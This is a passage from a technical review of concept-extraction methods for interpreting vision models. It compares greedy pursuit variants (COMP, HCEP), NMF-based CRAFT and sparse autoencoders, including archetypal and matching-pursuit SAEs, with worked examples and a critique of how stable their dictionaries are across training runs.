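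The argument for greedy selection in IP-OMP comes from information pursuit (IP), a strategy of always asking the question whose answer is expected to be most informative given the answers so far. In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) describe OMP as repeatedly asking which concept best explains what the current explanation leaves unexplained.

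A short calculation makes the analogy precise. Let w be the vector to decompose, and let z be a random vector whose entries are independent and normally distributed. We want to guess w·z, and each question reveals q_i·z for one concept. After some questions, the unknown part of w·z is r·z, where r is the residual. The unknown part of a candidate's answer is u·z, where u is the part of q perpendicular to the chosen directions. The correlation between the two is

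ρ = (r·q) / (‖r‖ ‖u‖)

and the answer provides −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits of information about w·z. The most informative question is therefore the one with the largest (r·q)²/‖u‖². This is IBD's selection rule without the sign constraint, and OMP only approximates it.

In the "living room" example with w = (10, 3, 2), "sofa" comes first and leaves the residual (0, 3, 2). Asking about "armchair" next would provide 0.85 bits, and asking about "lamp" would provide 0.27. "Bed" would also provide 0.85 bits, because a negative correlation is as informative as a positive one. The argument therefore supports IBD's way of comparing candidates but does not justify forbidding negative coefficients.

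It doesn't remove the main weakness of greedy selection either. In the "television room", "coffee table" is the most informative single question, yet "sofa" and "television" together would leave no uncertainty. Choosing each question after hearing the last answer makes sense when the answers aren't known in advance, but here the whole vector is known from the start, and the reader sees the finished list at once.

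### Preferring concepts that belong together

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) change the greedy rule itself. They decompose the weights of CLIP's attention heads, so their explanations don't depend on a particular image.

An attention head moves information between tokens. Its attention pattern determines which token receives information from which, and its value-output matrix determines what information that is. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions u_i and v_i, each with a strength σ_i. For an incoming token vector x, the head adds

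Σ σ_i (x·u_i) v_i

to the receiving token, multiplied by the attention weight. Each v_i is thus something the head can write. Gentile and colleagues map it into the space that images and words share, centre it in the same way as SpLiCE, and look for a few words that add up to it. The last four layers of the model they studied contain 4,096 such directions.

They call their selection rule Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP). In the paper's pseudocode, a candidate q has the score

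score(q) = r·q + λ × (average of q·q_i over the concepts already chosen)

and all coefficients are refitted after each choice under the condition that none is negative. With λ = 0, this is non-negative OMP. "Coherent" refers here to the similarity of the chosen concepts, not to the largest cosine in the dictionary. The two are related in an awkward way, since COMP prefers the overlapping directions that make recovery guarantees fail.

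To see the effect, take the "living room" vector again, scaled to length 1 as COMP requires. After "sofa", the scores with λ = 0.3 are:

| Candidate | r·q (non-negative OMP) | Cosine with "sofa" | COMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armchair | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Lamp | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Bed | −0.23 | 0.6 | −0.05 |

Non-negative OMP narrowly picks "lamp", and COMP picks "armchair" by a wide margin. Here "armchair" also leaves the shorter residual, as IBD's rule showed. But the bonus can also make COMP pick a useless concept. Suppose the dictionary contains "couch" at (0.95, 0, −0.312) instead of "armchair". Its dot product with the residual is −0.06, so it can't improve the fit, but the bonus raises its score to 0.23, so COMP picks it over "lamp". The refit then gives "couch" a coefficient of zero.

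Something similar may be happening in published lists. For a direction about the Californian coast, "ocean beach" has a coefficient of 0.13 and "southern california" only 0.02. Most reported coefficients lie between 0.1 and 0.2, so a bonus of up to 0.3 does much more than break ties.

### Easier to read, or closer to the truth?

Gentile and colleagues compared COMP with non-negative OMP and with taking the k words most similar to the direction, using lists of 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts. They measured fidelity by the cosine between the original direction and its reconstruction. To measure interpretability, they had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, rate from 1 to 5 how clearly each list pointed to a single theme.

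The words most similar to the direction formed very coherent lists but reconstructed it poorly, and longer lists barely helped. Non-negative OMP reconstructed it well but often mixed unrelated concepts, even in lists of five. COMP came between the two, with a much better fit than the most similar words and more coherent lists than non-negative OMP. This pattern held in all four layers. Gentile and colleagues call COMP's compromise the optimal balance, but how much fidelity to give up for readability depends on the purpose.

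The interpretability score doesn't measure whether a list accurately describes its direction. GPT-5-mini received only the words and their coefficients, not the direction or any images. It rated whether the words belong together, which is almost exactly what COMP's bonus rewards. The simplest method produced very coherent lists that described their directions badly.

Still, coherence can help if the direction has one meaning. One direction received the words "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards". None of these is right by itself, but together they suggest "two". A more varied list might have obscured this. The coherence bonus amounts to assuming that each direction has a single theme. If a direction combined "red" with "wheel", COMP might return several kinds of red and omit "wheel". One could test this by adding the embeddings of two unrelated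 words and checking how often each method finds both.

Gentile and colleagues checked their names against pictures. They retrieved the images that most resembled each direction from a separate dataset, and a language model with vision judged that these usually matched the names, particularly in the last layer. They also used the names to edit CLIP for Waterbirds, a dataset that puts birds in front of mismatched backgrounds. Switching off every direction whose names suggested a background or location raised overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%, and accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 47.9% to 70.6%. Switching off the same number of random directions slightly reduced both figures.

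This is good evidence that the lists identify backgrounds correctly. Other edits achieved less. Suppressing directions linked to unsafe content raised the rate at which unsafe text queries retrieved the matching safe image only from 29.3% to 29.5%. Neither the image check nor the edits compared COMP with non-negative OMP, so they don't show that the coherence bonus made the names more accurate.

The dictionary also affects the names. COMP uses ConceptNet, a multilingual collection of about 1.35 million concepts, and all three selection methods reconstructed directions better with it than with SpLiCE's 15,000. Gentile and colleagues point out that SpLiCE's pruning removes distinctions such as the one between "cherry red" and "scarlet red". But a larger dictionary would fit even random vectors better, and with more near-synonyms, the chosen names depend more on the selection rule.

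Another ambiguity comes from the singular value decomposition, not from greedy selection. The decomposition doesn't determine signs, so the pair (−u_i, −v_i) describes the head just as well as (u_i, v_i). But when coefficients must be positive, v_i and −v_i get different lists of concepts. The head writes along v_i for some inputs and along −v_i for others, so a single list covers only half of what the pair does. Decomposing both v_i and −v_i would fix this but take twice the computation.

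### Searching along a tree of concepts

Another way to constrain the search is to use known relations between concepts. A cat is a mammal and a mammal is an animal, so "vehicle" looks wrong in a list of concepts for a photograph of a cat. Hierarchical Concept Embedding and Pursuit (HCEP), a method by Nguyen and colleagues, therefore allows only lists that follow a path through a tree of concepts.

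Their dictionary uses the names of the tree but not word embeddings. The vector of a class is the average of CLIP's vectors for images of that class, and the vector of a broader concept is the average of its children's vectors. Each entry in the dictionary is the difference between a child and its parent. The difference between "polar bear" and "bear", for instance, might stand for white fur. A class is then the sum of the differences along its path:

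cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

This prevents the trivial explanation that a picture of a cat contains "cat". The search starts at the top of the tree. Each step adds one child of the current concept and refits all coefficients. To limit the damage from an early mistake, the search keeps several partial paths and extends those with the shortest residuals.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the geometry such a tree should have. The descendants of a concept should lie in a cone around it, the cones of siblings should not overlap, and the step from parent to child should be perpendicular to the parent. The differences between siblings should form a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle. A tree with L levels and b children per concept then needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions. This minimum is 38 for WordNet, the tree they use for ImageNet, and their CLIP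 vectors have 768 dimensions.

A small tree shows that ordinary OMP can fail even when all these conditions hold. Let "animal" be (1, 0, 0), with the children "cat" (1, 0.5, 0) and "dog" (1, −0.5, 0). Let "vehicle" be (0, 0, 1), with the children "truck" (0.4, 0.2, 1) and "car" (−0.4, −0.2, 1). The difference between "truck" and "vehicle" is (0.4, 0.2, 0), and 2.5 times this equals the vector for "cat". Ordinary OMP can therefore explain a cat entirely by what distinguishes a truck from other vehicles. This explanation has only one term and leaves zero residual, but it makes no sense. A search along the tree first compares only "animal" and "vehicle". Their cosines with the cat are 0.89 and zero, so the search correctly takes the "animal" branch.

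The argument uses Tropp's condition, which is easier to meet when fewer directions outside the correct set are eligible. In the example, the misleading "truck" direction breaks the condition with a sum of 1.34, but the restricted search excludes that direction. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the restricted search has a guarantee in some cases where OMP on the full dictionary has none, provided that the correct path is still among the candidates. They make a stronger claim in the abstract, that standard sparse coding "fails". The proof doesn't show this, since OMP can find the right concepts even without a guarantee.

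The small tree also shows a weakness in HCEP. Because the parent is the average of its children, the differences for "cat" and "dog" are opposites, (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5, 0). HCEP's selection rule uses the absolute value of the cosine and allows negative coefficients, so the two tie, and HCEP could explain the cat as an animal with a negative amount of "dog". The same tie occurs wherever a concept has exactly two children. Requiring positive coefficients, as IBD and SpLiCE do, would break the tie correctly.

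### How much the tree helps

Nguyen and colleagues measured precision, the share of listed concepts that lie on the correct path, and recall, the share of the path that the list contains. On artificial data with 2,187 classes, seven levels and three children per concept, HCEP had higher precision and recall than OMP. The same was true on ImageNet, on a ten-class subset of it, and on CIFAR-100, for which a language model built the tree. HCEP also beat a supervised concept model and a search that picks the nearest child at each level.

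When there was plenty of data, HCEP classified images about as accurately as the other methods. With few images per class on ImageNet, it was more accurate than every other interpretable method in the comparison. Keeping up to 32 partial paths instead of one raised precision further and took only a little longer, because the computer can extend the paths in parallel.

However, these measures favour a method that always returns a path. If HCEP ends at the correct class, most or all of its concepts are correct by definition, because the tree supplies them. High precision doesn't show that the features for "mammal" are visible in the picture or that CLIP relies on them. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the steps from parent to child in CLIP are nearly perpendicular to the parent, but this is weaker evidence for the geometry than it seems. Each parent is the average of its children, so the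 dot products between the parent and these steps always sum to zero, and only their small variation counts as evidence.

The restriction also limits which concepts an explanation can include. HCEP's explanation of a monarch butterfly image can include animal, insect and butterfly, but not the purple flowers in SpLiCE's explanation, because flowers are on another branch. If a classifier recognised cats by the sofas they lie on, HCEP's explanation would still include only kinds of animal.

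## Directions learned without labels, and whether they are stable

IBD, SpLiCE and HCEP all start from a list of names, so none of them can identify a feature that is missing from the list. The alternative is to learn directions from the activations and name them afterwards, as CODEC does with contributions. This removes the fixed vocabulary, but the directions are no longer tied to concepts chosen in advance, so a second training run may return a different dictionary. IBD's "sofa" direction, by contrast, comes from pictures of sofas and is meant to represent the same concept in every run. With learned directions, stability depends on the dictionary as well as on how a method chooses from it.

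### Factorising the activations of one class

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, learn a small dictionary for each class. They collect images that the network assigns to the class, cut random crops from them, and compute a pooled activation vector for every crop. These vectors form the rows of a matrix A. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then looks for two smaller matrices:

minimise ‖A − UWᵀ‖² with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

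Each column of W is a direction, and each row of U holds the coefficients of one crop. CRAFT uses 25 directions. The activations must also be non-negative, as they are in layers that set negative values to zero. Since no term can cancel another, each crop's activations are represented as a sum of parts.

One names a direction by looking at the crops with the largest coefficients. For "chain saw", the crops seem to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. A ResNet50 classified an image of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, and the two most influential directions were "dirt" and something like ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow.

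Finding the best U and W together is NP-hard. But if one of them is fixed, finding the other is a non-negative least-squares problem, which is convex. So the algorithm alternates between them, improving one while the other stays fixed, until it reaches a local minimum. The minimum it reaches depends on the starting point.

Different sets of directions can fit the same activations perfectly. Suppose three image crops have the activation vectors (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), where the first channel responds to sofas and the second to televisions. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce all three vectors exactly. So do (3, 1) and (1, 3), because (2, 2) is half their sum. One run could therefore find "sofa" and "television" while another finds two mixtures of them, and reconstruction error can't be used to choose between the results because it is zero for both.

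Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions may not be unique. They report low variance between runs, referring to experiments that removed or added concepts and recorded how the class score changed. However, two runs could produce similar score changes and still contain different directions. Each run also starts from an approximate singular value decomposition of the activations, so the starting point probably varies little between runs.

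Once W is fixed, explaining a new image requires only a convex fit of its coefficients, with no greedy selection. To rank the directions, CRAFT multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the resulting variation in the class score involves each direction. This works whatever layers follow, whereas IBD needs a linear readout.

CRAFT also did well when people used its explanations to predict the network's output on new images, a kind of test that IBD never had. On a task with huskies and wolves, participants who had studied CRAFT's explanations were right 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the session. Participants without explanations were right 56% to 66% of the time, and those with Grad-CAM, the best heatmap method on this task, 78% to 86%. On a task with leaf images, CRAFT was only slightly ahead of the best heatmaps. On a task with two kinds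 of fox, participants did worse with CRAFT than without any explanation, and no other method helped either.

### One dictionary for the whole network

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats NMF, clustering and principal component analysis as dictionary learning under different constraints. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also learn a dictionary, using a small neural network. They train on small batches of activations, so they can handle hundreds of millions of tokens and learn thousands of directions for all classes at once.

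For an activation vector a, an SAE computes

z = S(E(a − c) + b)

â = c + z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m

The encoder E has one row of weights per direction, and b and c are learned constants. S is the sparsity rule, which sets most coefficients to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation vector from the directions d_i, which make up the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these together to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ z_i

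often with an extra term that revives unused directions. There are three common sparsity rules. One sets negative values to zero and relies on the penalty λ Σ z_i to shrink the rest. TopK keeps the k largest values and needs no penalty. JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero.

An SAE therefore learns both directions that Doumanoglou and colleagues distinguish. Confusingly, the encoder row is the decoding direction, which detects a concept, and d_i is the encoding direction, which is what the concept adds to the activation.

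The encoder computes all the coefficients in one step, so no coefficient can depend on which other directions are chosen. If the encoder rows equal the directions, the "living room" vector (10, 3, 2) gets a coefficient of 10 for "sofa" and 9.8 for "armchair". TopK with k = 2 keeps both, and the weighted sum of the two directions is (17.8, 5.9, 0), which is much too long because the directions overlap. Training can reduce this error by making the encoder rows differ from the directions, but a single linear step can't correct every overlap when there are many more directions than dimensions.

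### How far two training runs agree

The loss of an SAE isn't convex in the encoder and the dictionary together, so the random starting values can affect the result. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this on large vision models. They pair each direction of one dictionary with one direction of the other, choosing the pairing π that gives the highest average cosine:

stability = max over π of (1/m) Σ d_i · d′_π(i)

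All directions have length 1, and a pair may differ in sign. The value is 1 if the two dictionaries are identical apart from order and sign. By a rough calculation, two sets of 2,000 random directions in the 768 dimensions of DINOv2 would score a little over 0.1.

They trained each method four times on the same DINOv2 activations, changing only the random seed. The dictionaries had 2,000 directions:

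| Method | Variance reproduced | Stability | Coherence | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.560 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.999 | 5.4 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 | 5.9 |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants that also accept negative activations. The ordinary SAEs reproduce the activations well, but their directions vary considerably between runs. Stability was similarly low when the researchers changed 5% or 10% of the data. In one case, the best match in another run for the second most important "rabbit" direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

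An average of 0.54 could mean that half the directions recur and the other half are new, which is how Fel, Lubana and colleagues read it as a first approximation. It could also mean that every direction turned by 57 degrees.

Evidence from language models favours the first reading. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired directions in the same way and found two distinct groups, one with close counterparts and one with almost none. They count a direction as shared if its encoder row and its dictionary direction both match the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with about 33,000 directions shared 42% of them on a small model, Pythia 160M. Two SAEs with about 131,000 directions shared 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B.

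Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings, so a single run misses interpretable features as well as noise. Agreement between SAEs rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries, which suggests that vision SAEs with far more than 2,000 directions could be less stable than the table indicates. As in the vision experiment, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did.

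Disagreement about individual directions may still be fairly harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate how likely each direction is to reappear in similar form in another run. They report that the stable directions carry most of what is needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns. The unstable directions also tend to lie in the same lower-dimensional subspaces in every run. Similarly, both dictionaries in the NMF example span the same plane and differ only in how they divide it. But a reader would still see different concepts, because people name individual directions rather than the subspaces they span.

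### Tying directions to the data

The archetypal SAE restricts where directions may lie. Every direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of vectors would be impractical, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues first reduce them to 32,000 cluster centres. If these centres are the rows of a matrix C, the dictionary is

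D = WC + Λ

where each row of W contains the weights of one average. In the strict version Λ is zero. The relaxed version allows a small correction, whose size a constant δ limits, and this lets it match the reconstruction of an ordinary TopK SAE. The encoder and the sparsity rule stay the same.

In the NMF example, this constraint removes the ambiguity. The averages of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all lie on the line segment between the first and the last. Only the two end points can reproduce all three vectors with non-negative coefficients, so every successful run must find them. But if the network really has separate directions for "sofa" and "television", and the two objects always appear together, the constraint rules out those directions. The runs would then all return the same two mixtures.

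On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised stability from 0.542 to 0.927 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. This is a large improvement, but the starting point could make it look larger than it is. In the published pseudocode, each direction starts at one cluster centre and Λ starts at zero, so if the four runs used the same centres, their dictionaries were identical before training began. Training an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres would show how much of the gain comes from the constraint.

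The other is that the directions resemble each other more. The stable rank is the total squared length of a dictionary divided by its squared length along the dominant direction. A value of 5.9 means that 17% of the total lies along that direction, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE. When directions overlap this much, even wrongly matched ones can have a fairly high cosine. One could check this by finding each direction's nearest neighbour within its own dictionary. If those cosines were also around 0.9, a stability of 0.927 would be weak evidence that particular concepts recur.

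Two further tests concern whether the directions are right. The first finds the direction closest to each of a network's class weight vectors. On ResNet50, the average cosine between the two was 0.23 to 0.33 for the TopK SAE, depending on dictionary size, and about 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE with the loosest limit. IBD decomposes class weight vectors, so the relaxed archetypal SAE's dictionary might suit it better. However, a direction very close to a class vector may only represent the class itself, and it isn't informative to explain the class "rabbit" with a direction that also means "rabbit".

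In the second test, which has a known answer, Fel, Lubana and colleagues made twelve sets of collages, each from a stock of 9 to 20 objects with four objects per picture, and trained dictionaries with exactly as many directions as objects. For each object, they measured how accurately the best single direction indicated its presence. Archetypal SAEs reached about 95% on average across four vision models, and TopK SAEs reached 81% to 83%. The TopK result is weak, because always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. The gap is good evidence that the constraint helps when objects appear in many combinations, but the test doesn't cover objects that always appear together.

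### Greedy selection inside the encoder

The researchers behind *From Flat to Hierarchical* chose greedy selection deliberately. Their matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) replaces the one-step encoder with a loop:

1. Subtract a learned constant from the activation vector and call the result the residual.
2. Pick the direction with the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Use that dot product as the coefficient and subtract the direction's contribution.
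4. Repeat with the new residual for a fixed number of steps, or until the residual is short enough.

Unlike OMP and IBD, this procedure never refits earlier coefficients. Here is what it does with the "living room" vector and its dictionary:

| Step | Residual before | Choice | Coefficient | Residual length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 3, 2) | Sofa | 10 | 3.61 |
| 2 | (0, 3, 2) | Lamp | 2 | 3 |
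| 3 | (0, 3, 0) | Armchair | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Refitting the same three directions would give 6 × sofa, 5 × armchair and 2 × lamp, which leaves no residual. Matching pursuit can't reach this solution because it keeps "sofa" at 10. But it doesn't count the overlap between "sofa" and "armchair" twice, as the one-step encoder does, because each step fits only the remaining residual.

The argument for MP-SAE is that it can better represent hierarchies of concepts. Suppose "animal" and "cat" have perpendicular directions, and every picture of a cat activates both. An ordinary SAE can use one fewer coefficient by learning a single direction for "animal plus cat". The "animal" direction is then inactive for cats, an error known as feature absorption. MP-SAE's greedy encoder can instead select "animal" first and leave the part specific to cats for a later step.

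To test this, the researchers built artificial data from 20 directions: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Parents were perpendicular to children, and the researchers varied how much directions on the same level overlapped. Ordinary SAEs merged children with their parents. Matryoshka SAEs, whose training objective encourages a hierarchy, sometimes avoided this but distorted the similarities between siblings. MP-SAE recovered the true directions when the cosine between siblings was 0 or 0.3, and partially recovered them at 0.6. At 0.9 it kept the hierarchy but lost the similarities between siblings.

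The test is easy for greedy selection because each sample contains either one parent or one parent with one of its children, and these two are perpendicular. Any other direction overlaps with at most one of them, so the sum in Tropp's condition is at most about 0.9. Greedy selection would therefore never choose wrongly with the true dictionary, so the failures at high overlap must come from learning the dictionary. The artificial data contain no case of the "coffee table" problem, which requires a direction that overlaps with two active concepts at once.

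The comparison on real activations covered four vision models: SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a supervised vision transformer. All SAEs had 25 times as many directions as the activations had dimensions. With similar numbers of active directions, MP-SAE reproduced more of the variance than the other SAEs on every model. Extra steps at test time kept reducing its error, because each step reduces the squared length of the residual by the square of the new coefficient. TopK SAEs can get worse when they use more directions than they did in training.

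MP-SAE's directions overlap more with each other than those of ordinary SAEs, but the ones it selects for a single input overlap less. OMP, described earlier, also tends to skip concepts similar to those already chosen. On image and caption vectors from CLIP, most directions of ordinary SAEs responded only to images or only to captions, whereas many of MP-SAE's responded to both. The researchers suggest that the first steps remove what is specific to images or to text, and later steps find what they share. SpLiCE handles the gap between image and text vectors by subtracting a mean from each.

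### Does this answer the objection to greedy selection?

MP-SAE shows that greedy selection can beat a one-step encoder, but this doesn't answer Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili's objection to IBD. IBD selects greedily from directions that other training has already fixed, however much they overlap. MP-SAE learns its directions together with the greedy procedure, so training can change a direction that often causes poor selections. IBD can't change its "coffee table" direction this way, because that direction has to keep detecting coffee tables.

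The experiments with MP-SAE don't test whether greedy selection is inaccurate either. As with IBD, that would require comparing the greedy choice with the best set of the same size, or with a convex fit, from the same dictionary. The researchers acknowledge that matching pursuit is not guaranteed to find the best solution and may be brittle under extreme noise.

There is even less evidence on instability. The results of the artificial experiments are medians over ten runs, and MP-SAE recovered the same true directions in the runs shown for low overlap. But for the comparison of reconstruction on vision models, the researchers trained only one SAE per setting and did not report how well different seeds agree. The stability measure from *Archetypal SAE* would apply directly, along with the check for similar neighbours, which matters because MP-SAE's directions overlap a lot. A test closer to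 the original objection would keep one dictionary fixed, add slight noise to the activations and count how many of the selected directions change.
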